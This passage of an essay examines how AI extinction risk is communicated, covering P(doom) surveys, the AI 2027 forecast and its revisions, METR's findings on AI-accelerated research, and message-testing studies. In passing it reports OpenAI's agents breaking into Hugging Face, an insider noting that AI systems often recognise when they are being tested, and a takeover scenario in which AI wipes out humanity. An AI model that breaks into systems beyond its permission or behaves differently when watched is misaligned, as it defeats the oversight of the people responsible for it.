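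Expert estimates of the risk vary widely. In a December 2024 survey that Hanania discusses, a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that even Hinton, after calling Hubinger's figure reasonable, added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

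The best answer is that if no method can support an estimate of 10%, none can support 0.01% either, and a government that does nothing is treating the risk as small. Véliz, for instance, says that predictions vary widely because people are clueless, but also that the low ones are probably closer to the truth, and she needs a reason for that second claim. Numbers also help people understand one another. "A serious risk" could mean 1% to one listener and 50% to another, whereas people who disagree with a figure know what claim they are disputing.

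Others hope that a good record on ordinary questions will earn forecasters some trust on this one. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that such a record shows the quality of a forecaster's predictions as a group but is little evidence about any one of them. When a skilled forecaster gives many events a 17% chance, about 17% of them happen. She could still be wrong about extinction by a factor of 100 without noticeably damaging her record on several hundred elections and ceasefires.

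A more promising approach is to forecast smaller disasters. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. It uses AI systems to estimate the chance that AI will cause losses of various sizes, starting at a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses as their dates pass, and then judge how much to trust the forecasts of larger ones. The systems currently estimate the chance of AI killing around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The method would fail if an AI takeover came without smaller disasters first, or had different causes from them.

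Narayanan and Kapoor's objection also doesn't apply to most of what insiders know. Hubinger has no special knowledge of the probability of extinction, but his job lets him know whether Anthropic has a plan. Coxon can report that AI systems often recognise when someone is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact" of the work, even though he can't predict what will happen by the end of the decade. Outside researchers can test his claim about AI systems. Statements like these are less dramatic than a one-in-ten chance of extinction, but listeners have much better reason to believe them.

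### Trust in the companies

In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies, including 45% who had none at all. Only 3% had a lot. Even so, most people don't seem to dismiss these leaders' warnings as insincere. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that only 26% of respondents to Politico's poll that month thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt. About half, according to SmarterArticles, thought the leaders believed what they were saying.

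If the two polls are comparable, at least 24% of Americans must both distrust AI leaders and believe that their warnings are sincere, because 74% and 50% add up to 124%. These views are compatible. You might keep your distance when a neighbour you don't trust says his dog is friendly, but you will probably believe him if he says it bites.

Distrust can even make the warnings more frightening. A dangerous technology is worse when unreliable people control it, and CBS News found that Americans tend not to think AI companies will manage AI responsibly by themselves. Low trust may therefore greatly weaken the companies' advice about what to do next while barely weakening the catastrophe claim. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

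The September insiders can't have caused much of the public's fear, though. SmarterArticles cites a YouGov survey for Yahoo News from October 2025, almost a year before Coxon resigned, in which 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity.

None of these polls shows how much the messenger matters, because they measure trust and belief separately. The weak result for expert opinion in AI Impacts' test doesn't show this either, because the experts' estimates were lower than most participants' own. A survey experiment could show everyone Hubinger's words but randomly attribute them to a company head, an employee who had just resigned or a professor with no ties to the industry. Telling half of each group about the planned share sales would show how much the marketing objection matters to people who hadn't already thought of it.

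## What happens to credibility when a forecast date moves or passes

Listeners can judge forecasters by how their earlier forecasts turned out, and naming a year makes that easy. In 2025 a group of forecasters put the year 2027 in the title of a story about an AI catastrophe. They later moved their estimates to around 2030 and beyond, and in November 2026 they moved them back. A missed or moved date should usually lower trust in a forecaster only a little, but headline writers and readers have often treated it as a retraction. One reason is that a wide range of years tends to be reduced to a single year before the public hears it.

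### A story with a year in its title

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents the arrival of superhuman AI as a dated story. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI over safety and now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The story opens in mid-2025 with AI assistants that companies advertise as able to order a burrito, but that often bungle such jobs. A fictional company, OpenBrain, builds ever larger data centres and hands its programming, then its research, over to AI. An intelligence explosion follows in 2027. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and a more hopeful one in which people slow it down. In the worse ending, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, AI wipes out humanity around the start of the 2030s to make room for its own infrastructure.

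"AI 2027" tells a detailed, dated story because its authors found most claims about the future frustratingly vague. A concrete prediction lets people check years later who was right, and writing out the whole sequence made the authors notice connections they had missed. They admitted the task was impossible to do well and compared it to predicting the course of a third world war. But one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had some reason for confidence, because a shorter scenario he wrote in 2021 got many things wrong but anticipated sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

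Yoshua Bengio recommended the story, and US Vice President JD Vance seemed to refer to it in an interview that May, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. Gary Marcus called it a work of fiction.

Most people who heard about AI 2027 probably didn't know what the year in its title meant. It was the authors' *modal* year, the one they thought most likely. Their *median* dates, by which they thought the event as likely as not to have happened, were later. One author has explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that by the time he changed his mind, the draft was nearly finished and moving everything to 2028 would have been a lot of work. The team added a note about the difference to the website in November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

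The most likely year in a forecast (the mode) can be much earlier than the median, because AI can't arrive before today but could arrive very late. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and he left at least a 10% chance that it would come after 2050. Someone who hears "2028" from a forecaster with those beliefs probably won't realize that he expects it to arrive after that year.

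### Later, then sooner

Kokotajlo's estimates moved later during 2025, and his group published a new forecasting model at the end of December. He wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario and that his own estimate was now around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. The Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026) reports in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the model's central dates were May 2031 for AI that can do nearly all of a company's programming and July 2034 for superintelligence.

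Several news sites reported this as a postponed apocalypse. Qubit's *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026) is Hungarian for "AI isn't developing fast enough, the end of the world must be postponed". In Bulgaria, Dnes.bg's *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага* reported that AI's destruction of humanity had been put off. In Croatia, tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* said the man who had warned of doom by 2027 had changed his mind.

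But the group's update gave no date for human extinction. It moved the dates for automated programming and superintelligence. News outlets had also reported the original extinction date differently. Antena 3 and tportal both summarised the same article in *The Guardian*, but tportal gave the date by which AI kills everyone as the middle of 2030, and Antena 3 gave it as the middle of the 2030s.

The authors judged their forecast less harshly than the headlines suggested. When they graded their predictions for 2025, they found that progress on what they could measure had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event that the scenario places 24 months after publication would happen after about 37 months, roughly a year late.

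Then the estimates began to shorten again, first in April 2026 and then in August, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described the change as slight in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had also found new methods, which used AI companies' revenue and AI's effect on programmers' speed. Their old method relied on the length of programming task that AI can complete, and nobody knew what length would amount to replacing programmers.

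The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed things down. The term refers to AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. In a statement quoted by Mother Jones, Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 "after all", and that he was "scared, sad, and angry".

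| Date of forecast | What the forecasters expected | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 as the most likely year, with later medians | Artificial general intelligence |
| December 2025 | May 2031 | Automated programming |
| December 2025 | July 2034 | Superintelligence |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 | Superhuman AI researcher |
| November 2026 | Probably 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher |

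The rows concern different achievements, so someone who reads down the middle column will think the forecasters changed their minds more than they did. In 2026 the same group also published *AI 2040*, a plan for governments to agree on a safer path to superintelligence. In a personal blog post, *The Good News*, Twyman mistook that plan's title for a new forecast. He had read the original scenario with "existential dread", wrote that the group had "quietly revised" its dates, and counted a slip of thirteen years. He considered whether the original urgency had been a good-faith bait and switch, but decided it hadn't. The group had announced its revisions openly, but a reader who doesn't follow its blog could easily miss the announcements.

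### The evidence behind the newest date

Most of the November change came from one report. Four researchers from METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research, and on 5 November METR published their conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the speed-up was 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of test scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

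METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed, with much less confidence, that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of it. If AI supplied 80% of the 0.9 increase, its help alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Even in the boldest version of the AI Futures model, a figure that high by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, on this measure, the world was five months ahead of their 2025 scenario.

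The result is fragile, however. At the bottom of METR's range, a total speed-up of 1.3 times, the same calculation gives only about 1.2, which would have surprised few forecasters. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR also warned that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

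Outsiders can do little to settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. METR takes no payment from AI companies but depends on them for access. One of the report's authors turned down a job offer from Anthropic during the project.

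OpenAI published its own report the same month, with fuller data and a much more modest result than Anthropic's. Mother Jones reports that on a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress. Its staff still valued the help, and many used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. Anthropic's methods may be better, or one of the two measurements may be misleading. Either way, a forecast for the whole industry that rests mainly on Anthropic is less secure than it looks.

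Lifland and colleagues used several methods, most of which gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. Several of the methods start from the same company's test scores, staff estimates or automation figures, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. The group wrote quickly because it thought the matter urgent, and described its explanation of why its earlier model had been wrong as highly preliminary.

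Others moved in the same direction but not as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also thinks many of the people who changed their forecasts were responding to evidence they should have used months earlier.

The press covered this change differently from the one in January. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, ETV Bharat and Infobae all contrasted METR's findings with Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown and focused on Anthropic's conduct. Readers who had heard in January that the apocalypse was postponed would not have learned from these stories that the same forecasters had since moved their date earlier.

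### Why detail persuades

A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague claim, even though the added details make it less likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this mistake the *conjunction fallacy* in 1983. In their best-known experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination. About 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. But every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so the first option can't be more likely than the second.

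Some critics think people took "bank teller" to mean one who was *not* a feminist. Another of the experiments avoids this problem. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two superpowers would break off relations. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high, although neither group had seen the other's question. The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made the break easier to believe.

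Suppose a listener hears a dated AI scenario and gives a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion by the end of 2027. If it happens, she thinks there is a 70% chance that one company starts it by automating its own research, a 50% chance that its rivals are then less than a year behind, and a 60% chance that the company continues because of them. The full scenario has a probability of 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 4%. It may still feel more likely to her than the explosion alone, because each event explains the next.

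A list of premises like Carlsmith's can make an argument less persuasive, because readers can doubt each step. They are less likely to stop and question the same steps when they are told as a story.

The extra belief may not last, since a detailed story can be visibly wrong in many ways. But a wrong detail should weaken the general claim only slightly. If the listener learns only that the 4% story is false in some respect, her estimate for an intelligence explosion by the end of 2027 should fall from 20% to about 16%, because most of the original 20% came from other ways it could happen.

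Some readers doubt a detailed forecast even before its date moves or passes. 一色, who has followed the technology behind modern AI for years, found that naming a specific year made the scenario feel more like fortune-telling. Readers who know something about a field may think that a forecaster who gives a precise date is claiming to know too much.

### What a missed date should cost

How much credibility a forecaster should lose over a missed date depends on how much probability they put on it. Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving by a certain date and a sceptic gives it 5%. The date passes without it. The forecaster had given that outcome 70% and the sceptic 95%, so the odds that the forecaster has the better picture of AI fall to 0.70/0.95, or about 74%, of what they were. A listener who had trusted the two equally should now give the forecaster a 42% chance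 of having the better picture, down from 50%.

If AI had arrived, the same listener's trust in the forecaster should have moved much further in the other direction, from 50% to 86%, because the forecaster had given that outcome six times the probability that the sceptic had.

A listener who misremembers a forecast can reason correctly from a claim the forecaster never made. If she remembers it as "AI *will* arrive by then", he looks wrong when the date passes, and she has no reason to trust his model of AI again. If she thinks he gave it a 90% chance, her trust in the model should fall from 50% to about 10%.

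Repeated misses should lower a listener's trust in a forecaster, even if she remembers the probabilities he gave. If he gives the event a fresh 30% chance in each of three successive periods, a sceptic gives it 5% each time, and it never happens, a listener who began by trusting the two equally should lower her trust in the forecaster from 50% to about 29%. Moving a date before it passes is different, because a forecaster who learns something new ought to change his estimate. It becomes suspicious if the changes always go the same way, since he could have predicted them and made them at the start. The AI Futures group has now moved its dates in both directions, which counts against the idea that it just postpones its forecast by a year at a time. It may still overreact to each new piece of evidence.

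Two forecasters have now given probabilities that people can score. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil of Mechanize. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, and Erdil puts it at around 20%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference and that the world needs a plan in either case. If 2029 begins without an intelligence explosion, the odds favouring Kokotajlo's view over Erdil's should fall to at most 0.50/0.80, or 63%, of their former value. If one has happened, the odds should rise to at least 2.5 times their former value.

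The second forecast of 2027 puts more of Kokotajlo's credibility at risk than the first. In April 2025 his median was already later than 2027, so an uneventful 2027 would have been roughly what he expected. He now thinks the year will probably bring a superhuman AI researcher. If "probably" means 60% and a sceptic puts the chance at 10%, a miss should cut the odds that Kokotajlo is right rather than the sceptic to 44% of their former value.

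That calculation assumes nobody intervenes. The November forecast holds only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the people making it are asking for one. If governments or companies do slow AI down, an uneventful 2027 would be little evidence against the forecast, but the public may not see it that way. Before 2000, programmers spent years fixing software that stored years as two digits, and when little went wrong on 1 January, many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary. If advocates get their slowdown, people will probably say the same about AI.

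People who remember earlier promises about AI have another reason for doubt. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years for one to beat the reigning champion in a match. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

Those failures justify some suspicion of confident dates, but forecasts of slow progress have failed too. On Metaculus, the average forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about 5 over five years. People rarely mock those who thought it was 50 years away, perhaps because when a forecast date is too late, there is never a day when everyone can see that the predicted event didn't happen.

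### Crying wolf

In 2023, scientists and political leaders had just begun to discuss extinction from AI in public. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who works on AI risk, thought AI capable of causing it was probably more than ten years away. He feared that by 2028 people would have seen AI's benefits and some of its ordinary harms but no catastrophe, and "that whole 2023 furore" would look silly. He also feared that politicians who had felt foolish would be harder to persuade again, just when the real danger might be beginning. He wanted advocates to admit openly that they didn't know the date and that it could well be decades off, while explaining why preparation had to start anyway.

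Some readers replied that AI would be doing such impressive things by the early 2030s that nobody would think the warnings had been baseless. Others answered that impressive products that seemed harmless would make people less willing to believe in the danger. So far the evidence favors the first group. In the autumn of 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, most Americans told pollsters they were concerned about AI and human survival. This doesn't fairly test Ó hÉigeartaigh's fear, though, because he was describing a world in which AI advanced more slowly than it has.

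A different reply is that advocates haven't made the failed predictions people accuse them of. In late 2024 the journalist Kevin Roose said AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing systems that didn't end the world. One defender of the warnings then asked on Twitter for specific predictions of catastrophe that had already proved false, and received none that met her standard. The 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause gave no date for disaster. Geoffrey Hinton had said that AI smarter than humans was 5 to 20 years away, so nobody can call him wrong before 2043. OpenAI delayed releasing GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misinformation and other misuse, not extinction.

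Her search was limited because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them already agreed with her. She also found real mistakes, such as proposals for strict controls on AI above a certain size when companies had already released larger systems without disaster. A proposal for caution isn't a prediction, but people understandably confuse the two. She accepted that the accusation of crying wolf would be fair if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appeared within ten years.

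Critics have a point that advocates can seem evasive when they give warnings without dates. Eliezer Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to say when he expects disaster, which avoids the risk of missing a date but makes his claim look impossible to test.

In 2025 another member of the community worried about AI risk suggested agreeing in advance that if the situation felt much the same in 2028, people should stop and reconsider their focus on doom. His parents had lived through several predicted catastrophes, and he suspected that some of the fear had more to do with people's emotional histories than with AI.

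A checkpoint is a good idea, but 2028 is a poor choice. Several people pointed out that most forecasters with short timelines considered the early or mid-2030s more likely, so an ordinary 2028 would be weak evidence against them. A date in the early 2030s would better separate people who expect fast AI progress from those who expect slow progress, partly because companies may by then have reached the limit of how fast they can add computing power. A checkpoint also works only if people write down beforehand what they expect to see, in terms less open to argument than "much as it did in 2025."

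### Giving a range, or no date

Some campaigners for a pause would rather stop talking about dates. They think the risk has been too high for years, so their demands are the same whether transformative AI comes in 2028 or 2031. In their experience, talking about timelines frightens newcomers without giving them anything to do, and leads people to abandon good projects because a new forecast suggests they won't finish in time.

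This is right about small changes in the date. But a halt still depends on some version of the timeline claim, and specific forecasts backed by evidence have helped get the attention of officials who have many other problems.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposes giving a range rather than a single year. He argues that experts disagree so much that nobody should be confident in either a short or a long timeline. In an essay written before METR's report, his own median for transformative AI was 2038, and his 80% range ran from 3 to 100 years away. He also warned that people treat a named year as the point when they may start complaining that nothing has happened, and he expected some of this in 2027 because of *AI 2027*. He suggested telling the public, roughly, that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040.

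That sentence would still be credible if 2027 passed uneventfully, but it might not move anyone. One person who told friends "between 2030 and 2040" found that they considered the range uselessly vague. Others think hedged language rarely produces urgent political action. They may be right, but in the experiment that gave Americans different dates for mass automation, a precise early date generally didn't produce urgency either. The experiment tested only single years, so it can't show how people would respond to a range.

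A very wide range is also hard to prove wrong. Nobody alive today is likely to see the end of Ord's 100 years. A forecaster can avoid this problem by giving probabilities for several dates within the range. Ord, for instance, gave about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years and an even chance by 2038. If it hasn't arrived by the first date, people's trust in him should fall very little. If it hasn't arrived by 2038 either, they will be able to work out how much less to trust him.

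## Starting with harms people already recognise

Campaigners can avoid much of the argument about dates by talking about damage that AI is already doing. *Present harms* are harms people can see or expect in their own lives, such as lost jobs, harm to children or the misuse of private data. Some campaigners recommend opening with these and raising catastrophe later or not at all. An American message test and a British trial support opening with present harms, since extinction came last in both as a reason to act. There is much less evidence that people who are first concerned about jobs or children go on to support limits on superintelligence.

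Campaigners who talk about present harms don't all want the same thing. AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* argues for presenting AI as something that affects people's material lives, and raises concerns about the power it gives technology companies. Campaigners who think this way aren't using present harms to lead up to another message. Trippenbach and colleagues, by contrast, worry about catastrophe but doubt that anyone can build a large movement around extinction. They hope that rules people demand to protect jobs or children will also reduce the larger danger. They would see a law protecting teenagers from chatbots as only a beginning, whereas the first group would count it as a victory.

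### Why familiar harms might work better

The *availability heuristic* is the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. After a plane crash in the news, flying can seem more dangerous, though the risk has hardly changed. Trippenbach and colleagues apply this to Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California whose suicide made the news in August 2025 and led to a lawsuit over his conversations with an AI. People who know his story will probably think such deaths are more common than they are. The same habit may make human extinction seem unlikely, because nobody can remember an example of it.

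The *self-reference effect* is people's tendency to remember information better when it relates to them. In a typical experiment, people who decide whether a word such as "shy" describes them recall it better later than people who decide whether it rhymes with another word. Any parent can imagine losing a child, but very few people can relate a swarm of microscopic machines to their own lives.

Both effects are well established, but the first concerns estimates of how often things happen and the second concerns memory, not political action. A father who remembers Raine's story vividly and overestimates the danger might write to his senator or just take away his son's phone. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate when people hear about AI. The other two parts of their psychological case, terror management theory and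 exponential growth bias, are no better supported.

They also looked at Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" rose a little when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, and barely moved when governments met at Bletchley Park that November to discuss AI safety. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped after news reports of three deaths: a Belgian man's (reported in April 2023), that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida (reported in October 2024), and Raine's. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until they rose with the coverage of Raine.

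That last rise suggests that a story about one child made people curious about the law. But the first two deaths produced no such rise, so a tragic story isn't enough by itself. Something about the summer of 2025 may have made the difference, perhaps the lawsuit or the number of people using chatbots by then.

Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss an awkward case for their theory. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, seems to have changed both opinion and policy, although few viewers had experienced a nuclear attack. They answer that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If that is right, warnings of extinction from AI may be weak mainly because nothing like it has happened, and a smaller real event could make them stronger. Their paper came out in November 2025, eight months before OpenAI's agents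 broke into Hugging Face.

### Jobs first and extinction last

Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, the foundation tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. The researchers kept the messages similar in length and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

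Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and asked which were most and least likely to make the respondent act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Researchers call this *best-worst choice*, or maximum difference scaling. The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people pick it as best, subtract the number of times they pick it as worst, and divide by the number of times they see it. A message seen 100 times, and picked as best 30 times and as worst 20 times, scores (30 − 20)/100, or +0.10.

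The method prevents people from calling everything "very convincing", as they tend to do with rating scales. With 60 showings per respondent, each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance in individual choices should have had little effect on the scores.

| Theme | Result | Groups that responded relatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | High, with little difference between the three messages | People aged 65 and over; women |
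| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters; the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | Low | People aged 25–34 |
| Mental health | Low, mainly because of one message | People aged 35–44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest average | People aged 18–24, who put it fourth of six |

The claim in the paper's abstract that existential risk did worst "across all demographics" is slightly too strong, given the result for young people. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups.

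The message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" accounts for much of the mental health theme's low score. People picked the theme's other messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude from the whole test that theme matters more than wording. They may be right, but with only three messages per theme, one clumsy message can lower a theme's rank by several places, and this could also have happened to existential risk. The large number of choices doesn't solve this problem, because it makes each message's score more precise without adding new messages.

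Messages about weapons of mass destruction had middling results, but they did better than messages about existential risk, even though an AI-designed virus could also kill on a catastrophic scale. Trippenbach and colleagues think this is because world events had put security on people's minds. Another possible explanation is that people can believe in a very large harm if they recognise its cause. That would fit AI Impacts' finding that arguments about people misusing power did better than arguments about AI as a new species.

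A best-worst test also can't show that any message fails. Suppose a respondent would sign a petition 80% of the time after reading about jobs and 70% of the time after reading about extinction. If she judges correctly and every other message falls between those two, she'll pick extinction as worst whenever she sees it, giving it a score of −1, even though she'd usually sign after reading it. The scores must average zero over all the showings, so some theme has to come last even if all six work well. To find out whether extinction messages move people at all, the researchers would have needed a group that read nothing.

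The test also didn't measure belief or behaviour. Respondents guessed what would make them act, but nobody asked them to act. Seismic had also already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in a five-country survey that June, and presented the test as validating that approach. The ranking may still be right, but other researchers should repeat the test with different messages before campaigners rely on the details.

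### A British trial with a real petition

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, wanted to measure something closer to behaviour. Its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who do anything about it. The lab planned to show separate groups texts about different harms and then see who would sign a petition or join a campaign.

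The trial took place in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, describes it as randomised and preregistered. The researchers scored each harm by how willing people were to act after reading about it. The essay gives four of the scores.

| Harm | Score on the willingness index |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
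| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The top score of exactly 100, for environmental damage, suggests that the researchers set the most effective harm to 100 and measured the others against it. So extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. Extinction was a seventh as effective as environmental damage only if zero on the index means no effect.

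More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, compared with roughly 3% in Battiston and colleagues' experiment. But the share who sign depends heavily on how many clicks it takes, and signing at the end of a survey may take only one. The result suggests that many people will sign something after reading about AI's harms, but the figure covers the whole trial, so it doesn't separate those who signed because of extinction from those who signed because of the environment.

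The essay is a second-hand account and makes at least one mistake about other research. It describes Trippenbach and colleagues' third psychological barrier as the lack of a hero or victim in stories of extinction, but they wrote about the self-reference effect. It also says Seismic found that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while Seismic's own paper describes this concern as steady at around 60%. The trial's order of harms is simple enough that the essay probably reports it correctly, but it may get finer details wrong.

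Both studies suggest replacing extinction with another harm, but they disagree about which one. Seismic did not test environmental harm, which came top in Britain. Jobs came top in the United States but scored only 58 in Britain. That could reflect a difference between the countries, between the texts, or between guessing what would make you act and being asked to act. News events also affect responses. According to the essay, anger about child safety surged in participants' written comments during the trial, in the week of a scandal over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok. Both studies took place before the break-in at Hugging Face, so neither shows how well a message about extinction would do now.

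The essay reports that anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial. People were also readier to act on harms happening now and harms to others, especially those they felt responsible for. This doesn't prove that anger causes action, because people who are already politically active may get angry more easily. If it does, that would help explain the ranking. Residents can be angry with a data centre's owner and the planning committee, whereas a text about extinction might frighten readers without giving them anyone obvious to blame.

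*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* finds the same pattern outside the trial. About 300 people came to PauseAI's largest protest, held in London in February 2026. Around the same time, a petition in one small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. The comparison isn't fair, because signing a petition takes a minute and going to a protest takes most of a day. The town's residents also had good reason to think their signatures would count, since a town can stop a building on its own land, while the London protesters couldn't expect one march to stop superintelligence.

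Extinction warnings seem to change what some people do. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports an Opinium poll from September 2026, soon after Evan Hubinger's warning. Almost one in four British adults said that warnings of a threat to humanity had led them to use AI less or, in a small minority of cases, to give it up. About a third of people aged 18 to 34 said the same. Some people may have cut down for other reasons that the question didn't mention, and using a chatbot less puts no direct pressure on a government.

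### From present harms to catastrophe

Critics of extinction warnings have often said that the warnings distract people from the damage AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in 2025 in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms.

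The result removes one reason for keeping extinction out of a campaign. It also shows that texts about extinction can raise concern about extinction, which Seismic's ranking couldn't show. But a campaigner who opens with jobs needs evidence that concern about present harms makes people more receptive to a warning of catastrophe. According to the essay, the concerns "stack", but Hoes and Gilardi's result shows only that concern about extinction doesn't displace concern about present harms.

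The closest thing to a test of the whole sequence comes from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, people in a focus group turn a dial while they listen, so that researchers can see which sentences they like. Engagious ran one round in late July and another in August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It recommends this order:

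1. Current problems, such as jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
2. The break-in at Hugging Face, presented as an emerging problem.
3. Future catastrophe, beginning with people who use AI to do great harm or gain power over others, and ending with AI that threatens humans by itself.
4. Specific government measures.

Engagious had planned from the start to win people's trust by talking about present harms before warning them of catastrophe. This didn't work well in the first round, when the script supported the warning by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found the citations fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced them with a simple account of the break-in. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that future dangers participants had treated as scaremongering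 now seemed real to them.

If this is right, agreeing that AI harms jobs and children doesn't by itself persuade people that it could cause a catastrophe. They also needed an example of AI doing something alarming, as the availability heuristic would suggest. The example in the middle of the script may matter more than the script's order.

The evidence is weak, though. Focus groups are small, and Engagious doesn't say how many people took part or give any scores. It also made other changes between the rounds. It added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. It dropped the argument that AI makes people stupid, which had done badly because users didn't think it applied to them, and added one about dehumanisation. Either change might have made the rest more believable. Engagious doesn't report trying the same material in a different order, so a script that opened with the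 break-in and never mentioned jobs might have done just as well.

Participants also heard a script in favour of AI, with claims about longer lives and abundant food, and found it unconvincing. An opponent with a large budget would presumably write a better one, perhaps about China, which already worried some of the conservative men. They feared American rules would bind only Americans, and most of them wanted an international agreement that would bind everyone.

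### Does concern about jobs carry over?

Seismic's own focus groups produced the most awkward finding for the strategy. People cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own work as a political issue, and they tended to think it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Jobs did best as a reason to act in the message test, but that test put political action into the question. The focus groups suggest that many people wouldn't have thought of it themselves.

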